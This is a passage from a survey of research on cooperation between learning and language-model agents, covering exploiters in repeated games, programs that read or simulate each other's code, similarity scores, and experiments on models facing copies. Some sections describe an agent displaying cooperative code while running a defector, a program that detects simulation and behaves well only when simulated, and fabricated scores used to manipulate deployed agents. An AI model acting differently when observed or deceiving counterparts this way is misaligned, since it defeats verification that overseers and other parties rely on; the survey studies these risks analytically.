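- **Removing the fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against each other, so they had no reason to learn how to adapt to a wide range of opponents.
- **Identifying the opponent.** At the start of each match, the agents received the probabilities of a fixed opponent or a signal that the opponent was a learner. They no longer had to work out from its moves how to respond.

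In the second result, uncertainty about whether they faced another learner helped agents cooperate. It forced them to adapt during the match, and an opponent can shape the behavior of an agent that adapts. This is surprising, because one might expect agents to cooperate more easily when they know that they face another learner.

Weis and colleagues then recreated the process one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify an opponent during the match and switch to a best response.
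2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. With PPI it earned about 0.9 per round, and with A2C about 1.25.
3. They let two of these extortioners train against each other. Each shaped the other's behaviour towards cooperation within a match, and training then reinforced the change from one match to the next.

The third step worked more reliably with PPI than with A2C. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first but sometimes fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

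### Defectors the agents have not met

These agents cooperate with copies that trained alongside them, but it is less clear how well they resist defectors. A constant defector should do them little harm. It is one of the fixed strategies they could meet in training, with all five cooperation probabilities at zero, and they learn to defect against fixed opponents that don't reciprocate. Those fixed strategies don't include opponents that remember more than one round or that have studied the agents.

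The second step of the analysis is a test of this kind, and the agent failed it. In that game, an exploiter that averages 1.25 leaves its partner with at most 0.5, half the payoff from mutual cooperation. That agent had trained only against fixed strategies. One that has also trained against other learners might resist better, but Weis and colleagues did not train an exploiter against such an agent. Their explanation gives some reason for concern, because it holds that the agents learn to cooperate by being open to extortion.

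*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) runs this test on finished agents in a resource-sharing game. In each of 100 rounds, six agents choose whether to claim one unit of a resource. A single claimant gets all of it. If several claim it, a fraction c goes to waste and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far. The cooperative agents all run the same policy, which estimates from the others' behaviour how many are taking more than their share. An agent that contests a lone free-rider's claim gets (1 − c)/2 instead of nothing, so it can defend itself, but the group loses the fraction c.

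Savcı trained the cooperators against a growing collection of exploiters, each of which had learned to do as well as possible against an earlier version. He then froze the finished policy and trained a new exploiter against it. He also tested a simple program that claimed the resource in every round. The table gives the free-rider's share as a multiple of a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything:

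| Fraction wasted (c) | Newly trained exploiter | Program that always claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

An exploiter took everything from a team trained only to maximise a measure of fairness. The new policy was much harder to exploit, and it wasted almost nothing when no free-rider was present. But when the team lost a lot by contesting a claim, the program that always claimed did far better than the trained exploiter. The exploiter had learned to avoid punishment by claiming almost nothing until the last quarter of the match, when the team had little time left to respond. The program kept claiming even when punished, and the team would have lost too much by continuing to contest its claims.

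A trained exploiter therefore gives only a lower bound on how much an agent can lose. If the exploiter fails, the agent may still be vulnerable, even to a very simple defector. Savcı describes the policy's protection as deterrence rather than immunity. When c was 1, so that a contested unit was lost entirely, handwritten versions of grim trigger and tit for tat held learning exploiters to exactly their fair share. The trained policy let them take about 1.8 times their fair share because it punished them only some of the time.

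*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with a fixed rule for punishment. Its agent does not see the other agent's payoffs. Instead, it predicts how the other will respond to each of its actions, and estimates the other's payoff as what it would receive in the other's place. It uses these predictions and estimates to learn a cooperative policy, which adds the estimated payoff to its own, and a defecting policy, which subtracts it. The agent switches between the two much as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does, but a different running total triggers punishment. This total measures how much less the agent itself gets from the other's actions than it would expect from a cooperator's.

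Morri and colleagues used the standard payoffs. In self-play, two agents that followed the cooperative policy reached mutual cooperation. Against PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, that policy alone earned an average payoff of 0.7, while PPO earned 3.7. When the agent switched between its two policies, its payoff and PPO's added up to 5.99 out of a possible 6, so PPO had learned to cooperate almost all the time. Two PPO agents together earned only 2. Switching worked both when the agent was still learning and when Morri and colleagues had frozen its two policies beforehand. In the frozen case, PPO was in effect trained to exploit a finished agent, and it found no better strategy than cooperation.

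PPO can learn that defection lowers its reward, but an agent that always defects will not respond to punishment. As with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, it can exploit the switching agent again after each punishment. This keeps the switching agent's average reward below its security value unless the punishments grow longer.

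## Recognising a copy from its code or its behaviour

The rules described so far learn about the other agent only from its moves and their payoffs. This takes many rounds, and a defector can profit in the meantime. But agents are software, so one may be able to inspect the other's code before the first move. If it recognises a copy, the two can cooperate even in a single round.

### Programs that read each other

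Suppose two owners each submit a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs in which neither owner can gain by replacing their own. Other researchers had studied the same setting since the 1980s.

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, and CliqueBot gets at least 1 against any other program. An owner who faces CliqueBot and submits anything else gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows. Defection no longer dominates, as it does in the ordinary single round, because an owner's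 choice of program can affect the other player's move.

A learning rule could use the same comparison in any game. If the codes match, both copies follow a plan that each can compute, such as the egalitarian division. If they differ, the rule plays as it would against an unknown opponent. Unlike PCM(S)'s signal, comparing code takes no rounds and does not provoke the other player.

Programs can also sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. A folk theorem shows that, in the prisoner's dilemma, they can sustain the same average payoffs as patient players in the repeated game. For example, player 1's program may cooperate half the time and player 2's always, as long as each finds the expected code in the other. The players then average 3.5 and 1.5. Reading code therefore does not solve the problem of equilibrium selection.

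CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program whose code differs from its own, even by an extra space. Copies that serve different owners will rarely match exactly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that two agents built on a language model are exact copies only if they share the model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the instructions in the prompt. A buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant have different instructions by design. Agents that run the same learning rule also end up with different parameters if their experiences differ. A more tolerant comparison could ignore spaces and comments, but no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

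### Cooperation by proof

In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors proposed a sturdier program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it always gets at least 1.

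It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Mutual defection looks consistent, because if no proof exists, both defect and there is nothing to prove. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy:

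1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Each copy's search then finds it, so each copy cooperates and P is true.
2. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it only has to follow what the code does. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
4. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that states "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and these two proofs together give a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L states. This argument is therefore a proof of L, and P follows.

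The same reasoning can also produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If P is the statement that CupodBot defects against its copy, the same four steps prove P. Two CupodBots therefore defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's.

A real program can't search forever for a proof, so DupocBot(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation") considers only proofs of up to k characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that its copies still cooperate if k is large enough, and that the results do not depend on the programming language. Duclaux and colleagues have since put the theory into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept for programs that are transparent to each other in a way that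 people cannot be.

FairBot recognises programs that will cooperate with it, including ones that look nothing like it, rather than copies specifically. This avoids the problem of rules that cooperate only with opponents that have a secret code. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 where CliqueBot gets 4. It also has to prove something about its opponent's behaviour, which is far harder when the opponent is a large neural network than when it is a few lines of code.

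### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is often easier than proving a theorem about it. But if two programs each begin by simulating the other, the simulated programs start simulations of their own, and neither program ever makes a move. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
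2. Otherwise, simulate how the other program plays against this one, and make the same move.

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, there are 20 levels on average. The program at the deepest level cooperates, the one above copies its move, and so on up to the real match. The copies therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

If the opponent cooperates with probability y, this program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y. Generous tit for tat responds in the same way, but to the opponent's last move instead of a simulated one. Under the standard payoffs, the opponent gets

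1 − y + 3[ε + (1 − ε)y] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y,

which rises with y as long as ε is below 2/3, the limit that also applies to generous tit for tat. The program itself gets 1 − ε + (2 + ε)y. Its worst result is 1 − ε, so with a small ε it is safe up to a small margin.

The three designs get the following payoffs in a single round:

| Program | Against a copy | Against a copy with one extra space | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
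|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation with ε = 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Simulation can't sustain every outcome that the folk theorem allows. Every simulation has to end, and the program at the last level acts without simulating the other player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) derives a limit from this for programs without a shared source of randomness. In equilibrium, each player must get at least as much as it could secure by deviating at some level of simulation if the others respond only from the next level on. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is still possible under this limit when ε is small, but some other outcomes are ruled out.

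For a long time, people wrote all of these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write them, and each program can analyse the other's code before it moves.

### A similarity score in place of the code

Owners have good reasons to keep their code private. It is also technically difficult for two neural networks to read each other, because at least one must take as input a network with at least as many parameters as its own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks to do this.

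Agents can often learn something about each other without seeing any code. They may know that they belong to the same model family, or be able to question each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might face. The result is program equilibrium if the distribution always identifies the right program, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if the distribution is the same for every opponent. In their experiments between these extremes, more information increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

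Oesterheld and colleagues reduce the information each agent has about the other to a single number that measures how differently the two make the decision at hand. Each owner submits a policy that maps this number to a move. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code base.

In the main example, which uses the standard payoffs, each policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each agent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate, because the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1.

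Suppose player 2's owner lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2. Both agents now observe a difference of d plus noise. Player 2 cooperates with probability 1 − 2d, because the difference has grown by d and its threshold has fallen by d. Player 1, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates with probability 1 − d. Player 2's average payoff falls from 3 to 2d + 3(1 − d) = 3 − d, so its owner is worse off. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it only makes player 1 cooperate less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both thresholds to be 1.

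They are not safe, however. With player 1's threshold fixed at 1, the payoffs are:

| Player 2's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

An opponent with a threshold of 0.5 never cooperates but still looks similar enough to receive cooperation half the time, which leaves player 1 with half its security value. A self-interested owner would not choose that threshold, because it could get a payoff of 3 with a threshold of 1, but a safe rule also has to cope with careless and hostile opponents.

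The paper's main theorem is that a difference score can sustain every outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold it to, provided the score's designer is free to choose how to measure the difference. In the proof, each owner's intended policy is to play the agreed strategy if the score is at most 1/2 and otherwise to punish the other player as harshly as possible. The score is 0 if both owners submit the intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else, so an owner who deviates triggers punishment. A score with just two values can therefore sustain every outcome that full access to the code can. It works like CliqueBot, except that whoever computes the score makes the comparison instead of the programs.

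A score of this kind could also sustain outcomes that favour one player, which has little to do with similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a second result for scores that meet some natural conditions, including that no two policies score as more similar than a policy and its copy. Under these conditions, the prisoner's dilemma and similar symmetric games have only one equilibrium payoff that is Pareto efficient among the equilibria, and it is the same for both players. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but the owners no longer have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

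When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning a best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection rather than the cooperative equilibrium. Networks that had first trained to cooperate with copies and to defect against random policies found partly cooperative equilibria.

### The similarity equilibrium

In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, similarity matters because the other agent observes it and reacts. Kundu and colleagues start from how an agent might reason once it knows that the other is similar. If the agent finds a reason to change its strategy, a similar agent may find the same reason. Write b for the chance that the other agent makes the same change, and u(x, y) for the payoff from playing x against y. In a symmetric two-player game, a strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

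u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s).

With b = 0, the other agent never follows and the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium. With b = 1, it always follows, so both agents must play whichever strategy is best when both use it. (If s′ involves chance, the formula treats the two agents' random draws as independent.)

In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, suppose that both agents cooperate and one considers defecting. With probability b the other defects too and the agent gets 1. Otherwise it gets 4. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

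3 ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 4 = 4 − 3b,

which means that b must be at least 1/3. Defecting only some of the time leads to the same condition. Mutual defection is an equilibrium only if switching to cooperation does not pay. The switch earns 3 if the other agent follows and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 3b, so b must be at most 1/3. Above that value, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium.

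The same fraction, 1/3, was the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains cooperation, and the lowest p − q at which a naive learner gains by cooperating more. In each case, an agent gives up one point for some chance of getting three back. In the earlier cases the return comes from the next round, whereas here it comes from the other agent reasoning the same way. In Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, cooperation gives the other player only two points, so their threshold is 1/2.

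They also bound the loss in other symmetric games with n players. If every pair has the same b, each player in a similarity equilibrium gets at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) less than under the best common strategy, where R is the range of payoffs. With b = 0.9 and a range of 4, the loss is at most 0.4 for two players but can reach about 2.45 for ten. A player in a large group gains the full benefit of a change only if all the others make it too. For values of b between 0 and 1, some symmetric games have no similarity equilibrium, though every symmetric game with two players and two actions has one.

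The definition does not cover agents with different roles, such as a buyer and a seller. It also gives no method for measuring b, which is easy to confuse with how often two agents make the same move. Two permanent defectors make the same move in every round, but if one switched to cooperation the other would not follow, so b is 0. Kundu and colleagues developed the concept mainly to describe how language models reason about similarity scores, and did not try to settle whether an ideal agent should reason this way.

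### Agents that infer similarity

An agent may have to work out for itself how similar the other agent is. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that do this by predicting their own behaviour as well as everyone else's. An ordinary Bayesian agent weighs hypotheses about its environment and updates them when it observes something. An embedded Bayesian agent weighs hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes both the environment and the agent itself. It goes through three steps in every round:

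1. For each possible action, predict what would follow, treating the action as evidence about which universe this is. Choose the action with the best predicted result.
2. Observe what happens.
3. Update the weight of each universe on both the observation and the agent's own action.

In a universe where the other agent is a copy, the copy cooperates if the agent does. The two moves are simultaneous, and neither causes the other in any universe in this model. They are linked only in the agent's beliefs, because the agent does not yet know what it will do or which universe it is in.

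In one of their examples, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build up goodwill. Each assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other runs exactly the same policy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies. The agents are copies and always make the same move, but they don't know this.

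Suppose that the chance of drawing a policy that would have made the moves so far is m. If the other agent is a copy, the shared history required one such draw, with probability m. If it is a stranger, the history required two, with probability m². By Bayes' rule, the weight on the copy hypothesis is now

β = αm / [αm + (1 − α)m²] = α / [α + (1 − α)m].

Cooperating instead of defecting raises the predicted chance that the other agent cooperates by β. Under the standard payoffs this is worth 3β and costs 1, so the agent cooperates if β exceeds 1/3. In terms of the prior weight, the condition is

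α > m / (2 + m).

Before the first round, m is 1, so an agent that thinks the other is a copy with more than 1/3 probability cooperates at once. A more sceptical agent begins by defecting, but every matching move lowers m and makes the copy hypothesis more credible. For example, suppose that α is 0.1. A tenth of the pool by weight defects for as long as the other player does, and half of the remaining weight drops out with each round of mutual defection:

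| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Weight on the copy hypothesis | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.34 | Cooperate |

The two agents cooperate from the fourth round on, since further matching moves can only strengthen the hypothesis. If the prior weight were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because m never falls below 0.1. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the prior weight should be high because simpler universes deserve more weight, and describing one agent twice takes about half as much information as describing two different agents.

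Against a constant defector, the agent in this example also cooperates in the fourth round and gets 0. The mismatch shows that its opponent is not a copy, and the agent defects from then on, having lost one point. It comes close to meeting both requirements of cooperative AI, but it is as unforgiving as grim trigger. If one of two copies made a move by mistake, each would conclude that the other was not a copy, and neither would cooperate again. A pool that included policies with occasional errors would make the agent more forgiving, but would also give a defector more opportunity to exploit it.

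Unlike the threat of punishment, this reason to cooperate does not depend on future rounds. Two embedded agents that have become confident that they are copies of each other would still cooperate in a round that both knew was the last.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, including the agents themselves. This is hard to arrange because each agent must consider hypotheses about other agents that are reasoning about it in turn. Meulemans and colleagues construct an idealised predictor that meets the requirement, but no practical program could run it exactly.

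Even then, two agents that always cooperate never see what would have happened if one had defected. Each may believe that the other would have defected too, and nothing in the match can confirm or refute this. Two agents that always defect can be just as confident, also without testing it, that cooperating would be pointless. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents built on large pretrained models and reports that agents that plan in this way settle on cooperation.

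### Whether a copy's choice is a reason to cooperate

Embedded agents and the reasoning behind the similarity equilibrium both follow evidential decision theory, which causal decision theorists reject. The two theories differ most clearly when an agent knows it will play a single round against an exact copy.

To a causal decision theorist, the agent's choice can't change the probability that the copy cooperates, so defecting earns one point more, as in any single round. An evidential decision theorist instead uses the copy's probability of cooperating given each action, which is c₁ if the agent cooperates and c₂ if it defects. Cooperating then earns 3c₁ and defecting earns 1 + 3c₂, so cooperation is better if c₁ − c₂ exceeds 1/3. For an exact copy the difference is 1, so on this view the agent should cooperate.

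The argument for the evidential view is that agents that follow it get 3 points when they play their copies, while agents that follow the causal view get 1. Causal theorists reply that this comparison is unfair, because an agent gets one more point by defecting whatever its copy is going to do (4 rather than 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects). They say evidential agents do better because their copies cooperate, and that each agent still gives up a point by cooperating.

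Causal theorists also have examples in which following the evidence seems foolish. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for chess and heart disease, and chess itself is harmless. Playing chess is then evidence of heart disease, but giving it up would not protect anyone. Causal theorists view a copy's cooperation in the same way, because the shared design causes both agents' moves and neither move affects the other.

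Evidential theorists answer that people who already know they like chess learn nothing more about their genes by playing, so the evidence gives them no reason to avoid chess. This reply also limits the case for cooperation. An agent that can already predict its own choice from its inclinations may learn little about a merely similar agent by making that choice. The link between the two agents' choices can't disappear in this way if they are exact copies in the same situation, because the same computation produces both moves.

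Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent considers what would happen if the procedure it is running had a different output. A copy runs the same procedure, so its move would change too, and the agent therefore cooperates. If the two moves are correlated for some other reason, the correlation alone gives the agent no reason to act differently. It remains unclear how to apply the theory to agents that share only part of their decision procedure. Meulemans and colleagues leave it aside partly because it is hard to formalise for decisions made in sequence.

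Program equilibrium does not depend on this dispute. An owner who submits CliqueBot causes another CliqueBot to cooperate, because the other program reads the submitted code. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend CliqueBot, along with FairBot, policies that respond to a credible difference score, and reciprocity in a long match. The dispute matters when agents meet once and neither can observe anything that depends on what the other will do.

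Even if evidential reasoning is right for the agents in that situation, it gives their owners a reason to replace them with defectors. Suppose two evidential agents each believe they face a copy. If one owner secretly replaces its agent with a defector, the other agent's belief does not change, so it still cooperates, and the owner who switched gets 4 instead of 3. The two evidential agents are therefore not in a learning equilibrium, although two CliqueBots are in a program equilibrium. Evidential reasoning supports cooperation only while the belief is true, and a defector gains by looking like a copy.

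### Defectors that imitate a copy

Suppose that agents cooperate in a single round with anyone who shows a certain sign of similarity, and that a share f of the agents showing it are imitators that always defect. A genuine agent gets 3 from other genuine agents and 0 from imitators, so it averages 3 − 3f. An imitator gets 4 from genuine agents and 1 from other imitators, so it averages 4 − 3f. Imitators therefore earn one point more whatever f is, just as defectors do in the original game. If anyone can copy the sign freely, agents face the same dilemma in choosing whether to be a copy or imitate one. Once f exceeds 2/3, genuine agents average less than the security value.

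How easily a sign of similarity can be faked depends on what it measures. A score based on answers to general questions would be easy to fool, because an owner could change only how a model acts when it can exploit someone. The altered model would agree with the original on nearly every question about science or ethics and still defect. Kundu and colleagues write that a score can justify cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other agent will behave strategically, and that otherwise it may be no more than a persuasive label. They found that some language models cooperated because of scores supposedly based on coin tosses or dice rolls, and warn that fabricated scores could manipulate agents in use. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by assuming that the score is credible and concerns the present decision, which leaves open who would compute it and why both owners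 would trust them.

A record of past moves is harder to fake, because an imitator has to make the moves. In the example with α = 0.1, a defector matches the embedded agent's moves in the first three rounds, because the agent defects too. In the fourth round the agent cooperates and the defector gets 4, but from then on the defector gets 1 per round where a copy would have got 3. The defector therefore does better than a copy only if the match ends after the fourth round. A patient imitator would cooperate until the last round and gain one point by defecting in it. Like an impostor that plays PCM(S)'s signal, it would do more harm by repeating this in many short matches.

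Code is the strongest evidence, but only if the program that an agent reads is the one that will choose the other's move. An owner could display CliqueBot's code but run a program that always defects. Simulation is also unreliable if the simulated program can detect it, for instance by checking the time or looking for a network connection, because the program could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match. The theory excludes both tricks by assuming that each program receives the other's true code and that this code runs on the same input every time. In practice, somebody would have to certify which program is running and what it can observe.

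With that guarantee, a defector gains nothing by resembling FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

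## How language-model agents treat their copies

Language-model agents can rarely verify each other's code. They usually learn about another agent from their instructions, from messages or from a record of past play. In experiments, researchers have told the agent nothing about its opponent, told it that the opponent is the same model, or given it a score for how similar the two are. In most cases, they also instructed each agent to maximise its own points.

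### No information about the opponent

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, the recent models nearly always defected, whether large or small and whether or not they reasoned before answering. The exception was GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, which cooperated about half the time.

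Kundu and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models, with GPT-4o again the exception. GPT-4o's cooperation probably has little to do with goodwill. In its written reasoning, it sometimes identified the better action but still recommended a random choice to "stay unpredictable".

Defection is the dominant strategy in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so the result shows that the models follow their instructions competently, but not how they would treat a copy if they knew they were facing one.

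### Telling a model that it faces itself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so each point contributed left its contributor 0.2 points worse off and gave the other player 0.8.

Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The second claim was false. GPT-4o, for example, actually played Claude Sonnet 4 when its instructions named GPT-4o as the opponent. Some instructions also asked the model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff. The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when the instructions named the model itself as the opponent:

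| Instruction to both players | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective welfare | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Neither | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Collective welfare, reworded | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Neither, reworded | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Own payoff, reworded | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

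In the first version, the models contributed more to a supposed copy when told to be selfish and less when told to cooperate. (One sentence in the paper describes a decrease in both cases, but the paper's table shows an increase under selfish instructions.) Without either instruction, the opponent's name hardly mattered.

The effects mostly shrank in the reworded version, and some changed direction. That version also dropped the reminders of the rules and the opponent's name in every round, as well as the request that the models explain their reasoning, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The reminders may have had some influence. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 cited a "SEVENTH reminder" as a sign that the game was competitive, although such remarks were rare.

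In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by having real copies of each play one another. They told the copies that the other players ran the same model, and gave them a single round and no way to communicate. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 means they reached the best joint outcome, and −1 the worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1.

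Gemini 3.5 Flash came close to the best outcome overall, with averages between 0.77 and 1.00 depending on the number of actions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, and most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. These middling scores are weak evidence of cooperation, because two agents that pick at random would score 0.5 under the standard payoffs. Sinishaw and colleagues also did not test a comparison group of models that were not told who their opponent was, so they could not measure how much this information helped.

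The clearest result is that the copies' scores depended on the type of game. Copies often did well when they had to choose the same action, because the same reasoning led both to the same choice. When they had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, worse than if each copy had picked at random. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games. Two copies with identical information could not do this reliably, so Luna's copies probably used some difference between the two sides, such as being labeled Player 1 and Player 2.

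Larger groups did worse. The smaller models also played in two teams of two or three agents each, and when each agent had three actions to choose from, nearly all scores fell below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost.

### Identity or expected agreement

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, tested whether models cooperate with a copy because they favour their own kind or because they expect the copy to make the same choice. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Their cooperation therefore depended on how they expected the other agent to act, rather than on recognising it as a copy.

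Identity can still matter when agents have no conflicting interests. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into groups with a common task. In one task, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. Any winner was acceptable, as long as the group agreed.

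When the agents could see each other's family, they split into factions along family lines. This happened in all 24 experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them. Groups with labels took 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The agents followed the labels even when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled them, so an agent would side with a non-copy that shared its label over a real copy that didn't. Colours had the same effect as family names.

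These results fit with those of Cuhel and colleagues if the agents used the labels as a convenient way to choose. An agent with no reason to prefer any candidate may pick one that shares its label. But these results also show that telling agents which others are their copies can make a mixed group less cooperative.

### Cooperation at 60 to 80 percent similarity

Kundu and colleagues told each model what percentage of its decision-making the other agent shared, rather than naming the other agent. They also told it that both agents wanted to maximise their own points and that both had this information. The similarity ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and each model answered ten times at every level. The payoffs were the same as in CoopEval.

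Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Each began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- **GPT 5.4 mini** defected at every level, including 100%.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of its answers, and then went back to defecting as the score rose further.
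- **GPT-4o** chose largely at random at every level and became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose.

Models that responded to the similarity score often treated it as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect. At 60% similarity, cooperating then earns 1.2 points on average and defecting earns 1. Cooperating earns more when similarity is above 50%, the same threshold as in the similarity equilibrium. Gemini 3 Flash switched sharply between defecting and cooperating at about 50% when it reasoned at length, and more gradually when it reasoned briefly.

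The models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of receiving cooperation so that the theoretical threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. The models cooperated mainly because they calculated that it would earn them more, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the other agent's welfare.

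GPT 5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. At 100% similarity, it reasoned that defection was the dominant action, that the other agent would reason the same way, and that both would therefore defect. This prediction is correct if both copies reason this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 used both arguments. In some answers at 80% similarity, it calculated expected payoffs and cooperated. In other answers at 80%, and in an example at 100%, it argued that two identical reasoners would both choose the dominant action.

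Cooperation was harder with more players, because an agent gets the full benefit only if all the others cooperate too. In a public goods game with three agents, Claude never cooperated, and DeepSeek cooperated in at most 42% of its answers. Gemma cooperated only at 100% similarity, and even then not reliably. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher.

### Scores that mean nothing

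In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from one of ten sources, which ranged from questions about decision theory to interests such as driving a bus. Most models responded similarly whatever the source. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated scores based on coin tosses and dice rolls as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

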